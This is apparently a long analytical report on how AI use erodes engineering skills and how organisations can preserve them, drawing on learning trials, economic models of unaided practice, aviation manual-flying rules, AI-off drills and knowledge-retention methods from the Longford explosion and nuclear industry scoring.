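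*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience may still be a newcomer to a particular kind of case, as may an engineer who moves from pipelines to gas separators. The paper also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn something false from an AI's errors. A graduate who reads fifty AI drafts that rely on a relief valve sized for fire to cope with a failed inlet valve may come to believe that the valve is adequate, much as Grangemouth's new operators picked up a false belief about the trip.

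### What routine work used to teach

Companies gave junior engineers routine tasks mainly because somebody had to do them, and the juniors learned from doing them. Nobody appears to have measured what each task taught, but some of it can be inferred from the work.

| Task | What the junior had to do | What it probably taught |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculations | Decide which loads or flows matter, then choose a formula | Roughly how big the answer should be, and which assumptions it depends on |
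| Checking drawings | Trace each line from one vessel to the next and compare it with the plant | How a fault in one place reaches another, and that drawings can be wrong |
| First draft of a HAZOP | Think of causes from a blank sheet, then see what senior engineers added | How to look for what is missing, and which hazards one tends to forget |

The Sleipner hand calculation uses easy arithmetic, but it is hard to see that the wall behaves like a beam. Engineers learn to see this by setting up many such problems themselves. Similarly, a junior engineer who sizes a relief valve has to decide whether the gas comes from a fire or a failed inlet valve, and a reviewer of the separator draft needs to ask the same question.

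Juniors also learned from being corrected. When a senior engineer adds the start-up bypass to a junior's draft, the junior learns about the bypass and sees that they missed it. If an AI wrote the draft, the junior may never learn whether they would have thought of it.

Even filling in a form can make people look at the equipment. In *Are we preparing engineers well enough for the age of AI?*, a forum discussion at the Institution of Engineering and Technology, one contributor recalls software that could tick every box on an electrical inspection form, leaving the user to untick those that did not apply. The contributor forgot to untick one and so recorded an earth electrode that did not exist. An assessor advised ticking the boxes one at a time. The contributor expects the same mistakes when AI fills in certificates.

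### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to an engineer learning on the job. In it, 52 programmers did two short tasks using Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. All of them had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

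The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a statistically significant difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to fix them on their own.

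They also watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
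| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those in the last three groups may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. The highest score comes from two people.

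Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The trial therefore provides evidence about learning something new at any career stage, but little about graduates in particular.

### Getting answers or getting hints

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also give up sooner after using AI. In three trials with 1,222 people recruited online, one group worked with GPT-5 and then lost access to it without warning for the last three problems, while the other group worked without it throughout. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

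| Last three problems | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The second trial screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

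In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the last problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, which never had AI and solved 77%. People who had the AI and chose not to use it solved 89%, with no more help than the comparison group. The kind of person who avoids AI therefore probably accounts for some of these differences, which weakens the argument for hints.

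Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey to practise mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or without either. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints without revealing the answer. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

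| Tutor | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% higher | About the same |

A pupil who would have scored 60 on the exam without AI would score about 50 after practising with an ordinary chatbot. A tutor chatbot that gave hints prevented most of that harm. However, KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor did no better on the exam than those who had practised alone. A manager who judged junior engineers by their AI-assisted drafts could similarly overestimate what they can do without AI.

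### AI tutors that improved learning

Other trials found that AI helped people learn. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class with group activities. The typical score rose from 2.75 points before the lessons to 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, so students gained more than twice as much from the tutor. They also typically spent less time on the AI lesson, 49 minutes compared with an hour for the class.

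In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) asked 334 students in Berlin to study an economics text for 25 minutes and then take a test without AI. Students who had an AI tutor throughout the study period scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had none. Another group got the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes, and did not score significantly higher than students without AI. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that this group would do best. The difference between the two AI groups was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066).

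Professional training also provides some evidence. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 participants and found, with low certainty, that AI tutoring slightly improved experts' ratings of simulated surgical skills. In Choudhuri's (2026) survey of 331 Microsoft developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, developers described learning new skills with AI, but the survey did not test those skills. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) cites research in which struggling beginners often overestimated how well they had done.

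The main difference between the two sets of trials is probably whether the AI could do the learner's work. The Trio programmers could ask for finished code, and the pupils could ask for the solution. The Berlin students only had to understand a text, which the AI could not do for them. Kestin's tutor led students through each problem one part at a time.

The comparison groups also differed. Kestin and colleagues compared their tutor with a class in which everyone moved at the same pace, while Bastani and colleagues compared theirs with pupils practising alone. A good tutor could therefore produce better results than the class but only the same results as practising alone.

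Kestin and colleagues also gave their tutor step-by-step solutions, because they did not trust GPT-4 to work them out. An engineering company can give a tutor the known answers to old hazard studies, but it has none for a new plant, so a tutor that works well in training may be less reliable on real projects.

### From one lesson to five years

An engineer may take five years to become a trusted reviewer, but Shen and Tamkin's programmers worked for about an hour and Liu's participants for about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest the harm from using AI could build up, because quick answers make unaided work feel slower, which makes it more tempting to ask for help again. The harm could also fade, because an engineer meets the same kind of relief calculation many times, sees the plant and has to answer for mistakes, and so has more chances to notice what they do not understand.

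The longest record comes from Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, who followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. The site enforces no limits on AI, but Yao linked its users to two major competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that these competitions admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it instead of practising. Yao could not assign people to either habit, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it supports testing junior engineers without AI, under supervision.

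None of these studies measures the ability to challenge an output. They test whether participants can give a correct answer, and a graduate could score 90% on a quiz about relief valves and still stay silent when an entry in the draft is "None". A junior engineer in a HAZOP has to doubt a plausible entry, say so in front of senior colleagues and keep the question open until someone settles it.

### Ways to train newcomers

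The evidence is good enough to justify having people learn some tasks without AI, but it does not show which training method works best for engineers.

| Method | In the separator study | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided cases before access to AI | Draft old HAZOPs from a blank sheet, then compare them with the known hazards | Not over a career |
| Framing the problem first | List what could overpressure the vessel before opening the AI | Shell uses it and reports good early results |
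| Explaining an accepted output | Tell a senior engineer why the relief valve is or is not enough | No |
| Practice on faulty outputs | Find the wrong entries and missing rows in a prepared draft | Some companies use it, without published results |
| An AI that gives only hints | Ask which flows to consider, and do the calculation by hand | Yes, with school pupils |

*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainee doctors should perhaps get AI tools only after reaching basic competence. For engineers, a set number of unaided cases is easy to enforce, but some people will need more than others. A company could require at least five unaided cases and then a pass mark, such as finding 28 of 40 hazards in two cases in a row. The Berlin trial suggests that delaying access to AI may teach little by itself. However, its students only read during the ten-minute delay, whereas a junior engineer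 would write an analysis and have someone correct it.

Engineers can continue to frame problems themselves first after they have access to AI. The consultancy BCG reports that Shell requires juniors to frame the problem, test assumptions and produce a baseline analysis on their own before they use AI to refine it. Early results reportedly include better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work. BCG gives no figures and mentions no comparison group. A junior on a deadline could write only a couple of lines for the baseline, so a senior engineer should see it before the junior uses AI.

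Having a junior engineer explain an output to a senior engineer helps show whether the junior understands it, but the junior could memorise the AI's explanation. To guard against this, the senior can change the problem, for example by asking whether the answer changes if the inlet valve lets in 40 tonnes an hour and the gas outlet stays open, carrying away 30. It does, because the relief valve then has to release only 10 tonnes an hour and can release 12. This method takes up senior engineers' time, which may be why companies are tempted to skip it.

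Practice on faulty outputs is the only method of the five that trains people to challenge the AI. BCG describes companies that put invented facts and unexpected answers into training exercises. Junior engineers should state their objection and take it to the decision owner, as they would on a real project. Some of the outputs should be correct, or trainees will learn to reject everything. This exercise should come after the unaided cases, because someone who has never sized a relief valve can only guess which capacity is wrong.

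### Who pays for the training

BCG surveyed 70 senior executives. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and 53% cited slower development of junior staff. Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted measures against deskilling. One executive expected entry-level employees to do work that used to require five to ten years' experience.

These are executives' impressions, and BCG did not report how many juniors their companies hired. Reliable 2026 figures on junior engineering jobs are hard to find, so it is unclear whether companies are hiring fewer graduates. Even a clear fall in hiring would not prove that AI caused it, because companies also hire fewer graduates when they cancel projects or borrowing becomes expensive.

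A company may still lose money by training engineers if many of them leave. Suppose two years of training cost £60,000 per engineer in senior engineers' time and slower work, and a trained engineer is then worth £100,000, after pay, to whichever company employs them. If half leave as soon as they finish, the company that trained them gets back an average of £50,000 per engineer, which is £10,000 less than it spent.

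| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Value of the graduate's routine work | £30,000 | £0 |
| Average gain after training | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Result for the company | £20,000 profit | £10,000 loss |

Before AI, the graduate's drafts and calculations paid for half of the training. If an AI now does that work for almost nothing, the company loses money on each graduate, although the industry still gets £100,000 of value for £60,000. Each company would then prefer to hire engineers that another company has trained. If they all do, there will eventually be no trained engineers to hire.

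The figures are illustrative, and the problem is smaller where people stay longer or where much of what they learn applies only to one plant. Companies can also share the cost. If ten of them fund a joint scheme, the scheme loses nothing when an engineer moves from one to another. It would also train enough graduates to compare the methods in a proper trial, which few companies could do alone.

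## Deciding how much work to keep doing without AI

Engineers who have learned to size a relief valve or trace a compressor fault need practice to keep the skill. If the AI does the work better, every job done without it lowers output today, and the benefit comes only when the AI fails. An organisation therefore has to decide how much work to keep for people, and which people should get it.

### The Singh, Ghosh and Dai model

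Singh and colleagues treat the choice of how much work to keep doing without AI as an investment decision over two periods. A firm's workers are less accurate than its AI, and in each period the firm chooses how much of the work to route through them. Routing more through them can mean deeper review, more hands-on work or sending them more cases. The AI can improve in capability (how good its output is when it works) and in reliability (how often it works).

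| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The AI's output when it works (capability) |
| π | Chance that the AI fails, so reliability is 1 − π |
| s | The worker's output without AI (skill) |
| h | Share of the work routed through the worker |
| δ | How strongly the worker's involvement changes output while the AI works |
| γ, φ | How fast skill erodes without involvement, and how fast it grows with it |
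| λR | Number of tasks in a period times the revenue from each correct one |

Output and skill both run from 0 to 1, the share of a standard workload that comes out right. The main equations are:

- Output when the AI works: α + δh(s − α)
- Output when the AI fails: s
- Expected revenue: λR × {(1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs}
- Skill in the next period: s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Because s is below α, involving the worker always lowers output while the AI is functioning. In the last equation, the worker loses skill by leaving work to a functioning AI and gains skill at a rate proportional to π(1 − π), which is highest when the AI fails half the time. Singh and colleagues reason that people learn both from the AI's good output and from having to work without it, so they need some of each.

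Skill holds steady when h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ). With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, which the paper uses in one of its examples, that gives:

| How often the AI fails | Share of work needed to keep skill steady |
|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 98% |

A more reliable AI gives people less practice at coping alone, so they need more involvement to maintain the same level of skill. The model expresses this irony, described by Bainbridge, as an equation. It doesn't include drills, but drills with the AI switched off would ease the problem because people could practice without waiting for a failure.

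The model assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill however little work they do. This is hard to believe of anyone who has stopped practising, which limits how well the model applies to senior engineers.

### Which people get the practice

Singh and colleagues first take a firm whose workers cannot leave. It sets a target skill, s*, for the second period and involves each worker just enough to reach it:

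W′(s*) = λRπ₂ − λRδ ÷ [β(φπ₁ + γ)]

The left side is the extra wage for a slightly more skilled worker. The right side is what that extra skill earns when the AI fails in the second period, minus the output lost in building the skill. β discounts future money, and the subscripts mark the period.

The least skilled workers get the most practice because they are furthest below the target, and workers who would stay above it without practice get none. Singh and colleagues give two reasons: weaker workers gain more skill from the same involvement, and wages rise faster at higher skill levels, so building skill costs less for weaker workers. In the equations, however, the output lost to practice also grows with the gap between worker and AI, which cancels the first advantage. If wages rose in a straight line with skill, the firm would treat all these workers alike.

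If the firm expects a more reliable AI in the second period, it lowers the target. Expecting a more capable AI does not change the target, because the worker's skill then matters only while the AI is down.

The pattern can reverse when workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages. Workers prefer the job that builds more skill, since skill raises their later pay, so firms can attract them by offering practice. Practice most strongly attracts workers whose skill is just below the AI's. Involving them lowers output only slightly, and a small gain in skill raises their pay the most.

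Job mobility can also reduce practice, because workers take their skill with them. If workers care little about skill when choosing a job, firms give them less practice than they would if workers could not leave. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that builds no skill earns more per worker than one that does (7.73 against 7.47), because it benefits from the skill the other firm built.

When workers can move between firms, practice can be worth most at intermediate reliability. If the AI almost never fails, involvement builds little skill and attracts few people. If it fails constantly, the firm earns too little from each worker to make attracting more worthwhile. In the paper's example, practice is worth most when the AI fails about half the time, which is far too often for routine engineering use. This peak weakens or disappears if people learn only from the AI's output or only from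 its failures. For an AI that fails 5% of the time, the more useful result is that making it more reliable tends to reduce practice.

A plant needs competent people on every shift, so it should not base the decision on either motive alone. If a company gives the interesting manual work to its best engineers to stop them leaving, its night shift could end up unable to cope.

Nobody appears to have tested the model on real firms, but an engineering company could measure its main inputs. It could measure skill by testing engineers without AI, and Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate from cases in which the AI was unavailable, failed validation or met something it could not handle.

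### The augmentation trap

A firm may knowingly choose to let its workers lose skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models one worker's use of AI over many years. In the model, skill drifts towards the worker's full potential multiplied by the share of work done without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half their work ends up at half their potential.

In a simple version, where the AI helps experts and beginners equally, output is S + au − u², where S is skill, a is what the AI adds and u is the share of AI use. Suppose full potential and a are both 1. With the learning rate (30% a year) and discount rate (10% a year) from one of the paper's charts, the best choice is u = 0.125. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, stays above 1 for almost seven years and eventually settles at 0.98. The firm still comes out ahead because the early gains outweigh the small later loss.

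Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. The augmentation trap is a narrower case in which the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if the AI had never been introduced. It can happen when whoever sets AI use plans over a shorter period than the worker, or ignores the skill's value outside the job. In their example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, and the worker's skill settles at 75% of potential. A worker planning a ten-year career would set AI use at 14% and keep 86% of potential skill.

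Neither model includes harm to people outside the firm. If a mishandled fault could injure a plant's neighbours, even a patient manager who counts only output and wages will maintain too little operator skill.

Starting skill can matter too. In Caosun and Aral's model, workers' skill levels can diverge permanently when AI helps beginners much more than experts. In one example, workers who start below a third of their potential end with no skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. This supports giving newcomers unaided work early, but the model assumes that using AI never builds skill, and some of the tutoring trials found that it can.

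In another model, from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI help can also lower long-run productivity because it replaces learning. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds that management accounts do not record the time needed to rebuild lost skill. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's pay to the team's skill several years later, much as companies delay share bonuses.

### When practice pays for itself

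A simplified version of the first model shows what an organisation has to weigh. The figures are illustrative. δ is set to 1, so work routed through the engineer meets the engineer's own standard. The AI's output is 0.9 and the engineer's is 0.6. The AI fails 5% of the time, and the engineer does a fifth of the work.

- Output lost now: 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057
- Output gained later, if the practice preserves 0.3 of skill: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015

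Practice therefore pays only if output during a failure is worth about four times as much as normal output. The multiple rises quickly as the AI improves:

| How often the AI fails | Lost now | Gained later | How much more failure output must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.8 times |
| 5% | 0.057 | 0.015 | 3.8 times |
| 1% | 0.059 | 0.003 | 20 times |
| 0.1% | 0.060 | 0.0003 | 200 times |

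In ordinary design work, a correct task may not be worth even four times as much during an AI failure as it normally is, because a calculation can often wait until the AI is back. At a plant, 200 times can be realistic. For example, a correct task normally worth £100 would be worth £20,000 during a failure if one botched attempt in 50 led to a £1 million loss.

The least well-supported number in the calculation is the 0.3 of skill preserved. Under Singh and colleagues' skill equation, with the same φ and γ as before, doing a fifth of the work preserves only about 0.02 in one period. Failure output would then have to be worth about 60 times normal output. The result therefore depends heavily on how much skill each hour of practice preserves, although these rates are also illustrative.

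Short, concentrated practice could therefore be much more worthwhile than doing a fixed share of routine work without AI. Four half-day drills a year take up about 1% of an engineer's time. Even if the drills produce nothing useful, they reduce output by at most 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. At a 5% failure rate, with output valued at normal prices, the drills make up for that loss if they preserve 0.18 of skill. Nobody appears to have measured whether 16 hours a year would preserve that much skill in engineers, so an organisation would have to test their unaided performance.

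### What aviation asks of pilots

Airlines have faced this decision for decades. American rules require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the American aviation regulator, also encourages pilots to fly by hand on passenger flights, at times for the whole departure and arrival.

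The guidance lets the captain choose the moment, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. An engineering company would be setting the same sort of quota if it required staff to do 20% of their work without AI. Engineers could meet it with the easiest fifth of their work and never practise a difficult diagnosis.

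The FAA also warns that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's real skill. It recommends including surprises and continuing each exercise to a realistic end point. In an exercise where the trim system runs away and pushes the nose up or down, the crew should diagnose the fault, talk to air traffic control and land the damaged aircraft, because stopping once the aircraft is steady would leave much of the job untested.

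The European regulator is more cautious about pilots practising manual flying with passengers on board. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also only advisory, asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise and to use flight data to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

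Monitoring flight data can also discourage pilots from practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which respondents said pilots avoid manual flying for fear that the monitoring system will flag small deviations. Less experienced pilots practised least, although they needed it most. Three in ten airlines said they knew little about their pilots' manual skills. The survey was small and relied on managers' answers, so it is better evidence of the obstacles to practice than of how much skill pilots have lost.

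### Simulators and live work

Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, argued that simulators build basic skills but are forgiving, while real flights add changing weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise. Real flights also build confidence, but an airline cannot shut down an engine with passengers aboard to see how the crew responds, so it needs simulators for the worst failures.

The same division works for a plant. On a simulator, a crew can practise responding when the separator's inlet valve fails open while one pressure transmitter reads low. On the real plant, the crew can work a quiet shift without the AI's alarm ranking and fault diagnosis, while the relief valve, the trips and the ordinary alarms stay in service. Live work also reveals practical problems that may not appear on a simulator, such as a procedure that refers to a screen only the AI provides.

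Design engineers can practice without AI on an old hazard study with known answers, which serves as the simulator, and on part of a current project, which serves as live work. The current project gives the engineer real drawings, with their gaps and mistakes, and produces something the company can use. If the company then compares the engineer's analysis with an AI's separate analysis, as it would any other, the practice doesn't have to make the final study worse.

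### Running a drill with the AI off

The organisation starts with the skills it needs during a failure. At the separator, these might be reading the plant's state from instruments, tracing a fault and deciding when to shut down. Writing a HAZOP is not among them because it can usually wait.

The plant then decides how long its staff must be able to work without AI. One proposal would require chemical plants to prove they can run without it for 24 to 72 hours. No regulator appears to require this, and the right figure depends on the plant. If the crew can shut the separator down safely in four hours, safety requires four hours of competent unaided work, and running for longer is a commercial choice. If a cyber attack could disable the AI for three days and the plant has to keep supplying gas, 72 hours is more suitable. That covers six 12-hour shifts, so more than one crew needs to practise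 working without AI.

The crew also needs to know when to stop using the AI. Reasons to stop could include missing sensor data, unstable recommendations, or instrument readings that don't match the AI's diagnosis. The control room operator should have the authority to switch it off without waiting for a manager or a software team.

Suppose the company tells crews that a drill will take place this month, but not when or what will fail. The AI goes down during a simulated night shift, and one transmitter gives a false reading. The target is to have the separator stable within 30 minutes, and the drill continues until the crew has handed over to the next shift or completed a shutdown. The results are invented:

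| Crew | Time to stable operation | Found the false reading? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 minutes | Yes | Repeats the drill in six months with a different fault |
| B | 28 minutes | No, it blamed the inlet valve | Gives the crew practice on instrument faults and tests it again |
| C | 65 minutes | Yes | Adds an experienced operator to the shift until the crew passes |

Crew B met the time target but misunderstood the plant, so it would have passed a test that measured only time. Crew A's success is also weak evidence, since a crew that fails one drill in five on average would still pass three in a row about half the time.

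If several crews fail, the company may need to change more than their training. It could restore a display that works without AI, rewrite a procedure or let the AI control less of the plant until the crews improve. After a real failure, the AI can return first as an adviser while people continue to run the plant. That gives them more practice and shows whether the fault has gone.

### When a skill can go

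A company can stop maintaining a fallback skill if it has another reliable backup, such as a second system. If two systems are each down 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at once only 0.25% of the time. By the earlier calculation, unaided output while both are down would have to be worth about 80 times normal output to justify practicing without AI.

But two products from different vendors may rely on the same language model or network. If one failure in five disables both, people have to take over at least 1% of the time, four times the rate from the simple calculation. A conventional program that uses fixed equations and its own sensors is a better backup for an AI than another AI of the same kind.

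Instead of drilling the crew to run the plant without AI, a company can rely on a safe shutdown that needs no expert. If 20 people each spend 16 hours a year on drills at £100 an hour, the drills cost £32,000 a year. If each shutdown costs £50,000 in lost production and the AI has one long failure every five years, shutdowns cost an average of £10,000 a year and are cheaper than drills. With two long failures a year, shutdowns cost £100,000 a year, and drills are cheaper if they let the crew keep the plant running safely.

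Some plants cannot simply stop, because people depend on their water or power and because restarting can itself be dangerous. A shutdown system also needs someone to test it. The trip at Grangemouth could have closed the valve without an expert, but it had been disconnected for years.

A company that lets go of a skill it still needs will be slow to recover it. In Caosun and Aral's model, with their illustrative learning rate, people who go back to working without AI take about 2.3 years to regain half of the skill they lost. Before letting a skill go, the company should therefore actually run the backup or the shutdown, with the AI off and the experts absent.

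## Retaining what experienced engineers know when they leave

Practice and testing maintain the skills of people who stay, but they cannot replace the knowledge an organisation loses when an experienced engineer retires, resigns or moves to another office. An Australian gas plant lost such knowledge in the 1990s even though its engineers still worked for the company.

### The Longford explosion

Esso's plant at Longford processed gas for the Australian state of Victoria. On 25 September 1998, pumps in Gas Plant 1 stopped, cutting off the flow of warm "lean oil", which absorbs heavier hydrocarbons from the gas. Without the oil, some equipment became so cold that its steel turned brittle. When operators restarted the flow, the warm oil cracked a vessel, and the escaping vapour exploded.

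Two employees died and eight were injured. Homes and factories went without gas for 9 to 19 days (Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*). The state government ordered a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers. The Commission asked why Esso had never carried out a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1, although the company's own management system required one (Oil & Gas Journal, *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*). With a HAZOP, the Commission said, operators and supervisors would not have "remained ignorant of the hazards" of losing the oil flow. It concluded that the ultimate cause was a failure to give employees the knowledge they needed (Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*). A jury later found Esso guilty of 11 criminal charges under the state's safety law (O'Meara, 2001, *Impact of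 the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice*).

Esso moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne in 1992. They still gave support from there, and operators took on more of the troubleshooting between 1993 and 1997, according to Clarke's *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (2000). A summary for insurers by Lloyd's Market Association (2025) lists the move among the factors in the 1998 accident. Operators lost easy access to engineering knowledge, and engineers came to understand less about the plant's problems.

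Nobody can test whether engineers on site would have prevented the explosion, and one operator's evidence gives some reason to doubt it. *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999), an article in a campaigning newspaper, reported that Grant Cummings, a control room operator, told the Commission that in 17 years with Esso nobody had directed him to read the operating manuals or taught him the minimum safe temperatures for the equipment. If he spent all those years at Longford, engineers were on site for roughly the first ten, and working near them had not been enough to pass on what they knew.

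### How departures weaken the use of AI

The Longford accident involved no AI. A plant that uses AI relies on its experienced people in at least four more ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| What the expert does | What happens without the expert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises an output that is wrong for this plant | The reviewer accepts it | Partial: experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but that was general expertise, not knowledge of one site |
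| Writes test cases and confirms the answers | The organisation cannot tell whether a new model is better or worse on its own plant | Inferred |
| Knows things that nobody wrote down | The AI works without them | Grangemouth had no record that anyone had disconnected the trip |
| Notices that a document is out of date | The AI repeats the error | Grangemouth's diagrams still showed the trip |

The last row should be read with caution, because Grangemouth's diagrams stayed wrong even though many operators knew about the errors. Keeping experts makes it possible to correct such errors, but somebody still has to ask them and change the diagrams.

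Operational experience and an understanding of the setting are also among the areas of competence where Siddique expects AI to be weakest, so a departing expert tends to take away what the AI is least able to supply. This inference combines separate pieces of evidence, and no study appears to have followed AI-assisted work at a plant while its experts left.

### Ranking posts by what the organisation would lose

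An organisation cannot interview everyone at length, so it needs to know whom to interview first. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American public power company, developed a scoring method for its nuclear plants. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) describes the method, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes it in its 2017 guidance, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*. Managers give each post two scores and multiply them.

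| Score | When the person is likely to leave | What the post requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3 to 5 years to learn; no replacement ready |
| 4 | In the third year | Critical knowledge with some documents, or some duplication at other sites; 2 to 4 years to learn |
| 3 | In the fourth year | Important knowledge that is documented or that others on site share; 1 to 2 years to learn |
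| 2 | In the fifth year | Knowledge covered by current procedures; under a year to learn |
| 1 | In the sixth year or later | Common knowledge that outside recruits already have |

Suppose the engineer who knows the separator best plans to retire in the third year, which scores 4. Nobody else knows why the relief system is the way it is, and a successor would need four years to learn, so the post scores 5. Multiplying the two scores gives a total of 20. A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, 16 to 19 for a staffing plan, and 10 to 15 for thinking ahead about how to fill the post. Below 10, managers only need to note what the post does and whether they will have to replace the person.

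In this example, even immediate action comes late, because the engineer will leave before a successor has had four years to learn. A year earlier, the same post would have scored only 3 × 5 = 15, and managers might have waited. To guard against this, the IAEA advises a retention plan for anyone whose post scores 5, regardless of when they expect to leave. This also covers people who resign or are promoted without warning.

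The IAEA warns that managers tend to score their best performers too highly, so a group of managers should review the scores together. AI could lead managers to score too low instead. If the company loads an engineer's reports into a chat system, a manager may decide that the knowledge is now "documented" and lower the post's score from 5 to 3. That would reduce the total to 12 and end the retention plan, even though the reports may never have contained the reasoning that made the engineer hard to replace.

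TVA also scores individual pieces of knowledge 1, 3 or 5 on each of importance, rarity and how hard they would be to recover, then multiplies the three scores. Knowing how operators use the separator's start-up bypass is important (5), but every shift knows it (1) and a newcomer can learn it by watching (1), so it scores 5. The reason the site moved a valve in 2009 may be just as important (5), but only the departing engineer knows it (5) and nobody could work it out afterwards (5). It scores 125, so the first interview should start with it.

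The method is still in use. Eskom's *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024), from the South African power company, scores posts with similar factors. The IAEA describes TVA's use of the method as successful but acknowledges that implementation is often weak. It suggests completing more than 80% of the retention plans as one measure of success. A company could meet that target with interviews that no successor reads, so it also needs to test what the successor can do.

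### What manuals leave out

Some of what experts know is never written in a manual because it develops in conversation. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers in the 1980s. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 2016; first published in 1996) describes how they worked and how talking about their work helped them succeed. The company gave them official service manuals, but according to Books in Progress, they solved the most baffling faults by discussing them and learned most from "war stories" about how colleagues had worked through a difficult repair.

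Technicians told these stories when they knew many facts about a machine but could not fit them together. A story about a similar fault helped them see which facts might matter, and telling it shared the experience with colleagues who had not been there. Their knowledge covered people as well as machines. Geiger (2008) notes in the review *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* that Orr saw the job as maintaining a relationship between technicians, customers and copiers. In a process plant, the equivalent might be knowing that one shift opens the bypass earlier than the others.

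Xerox later built Eureka, a database in which technicians shared repair tips. It reached all 25,000 technicians and cut service costs by 5 to 10%, according to daily.dev's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, a summary of a book chapter. The summary does not include the calculation behind the savings figure. Still, Eureka suggests that people who use this knowledge can write some of it down when they are writing for each other.

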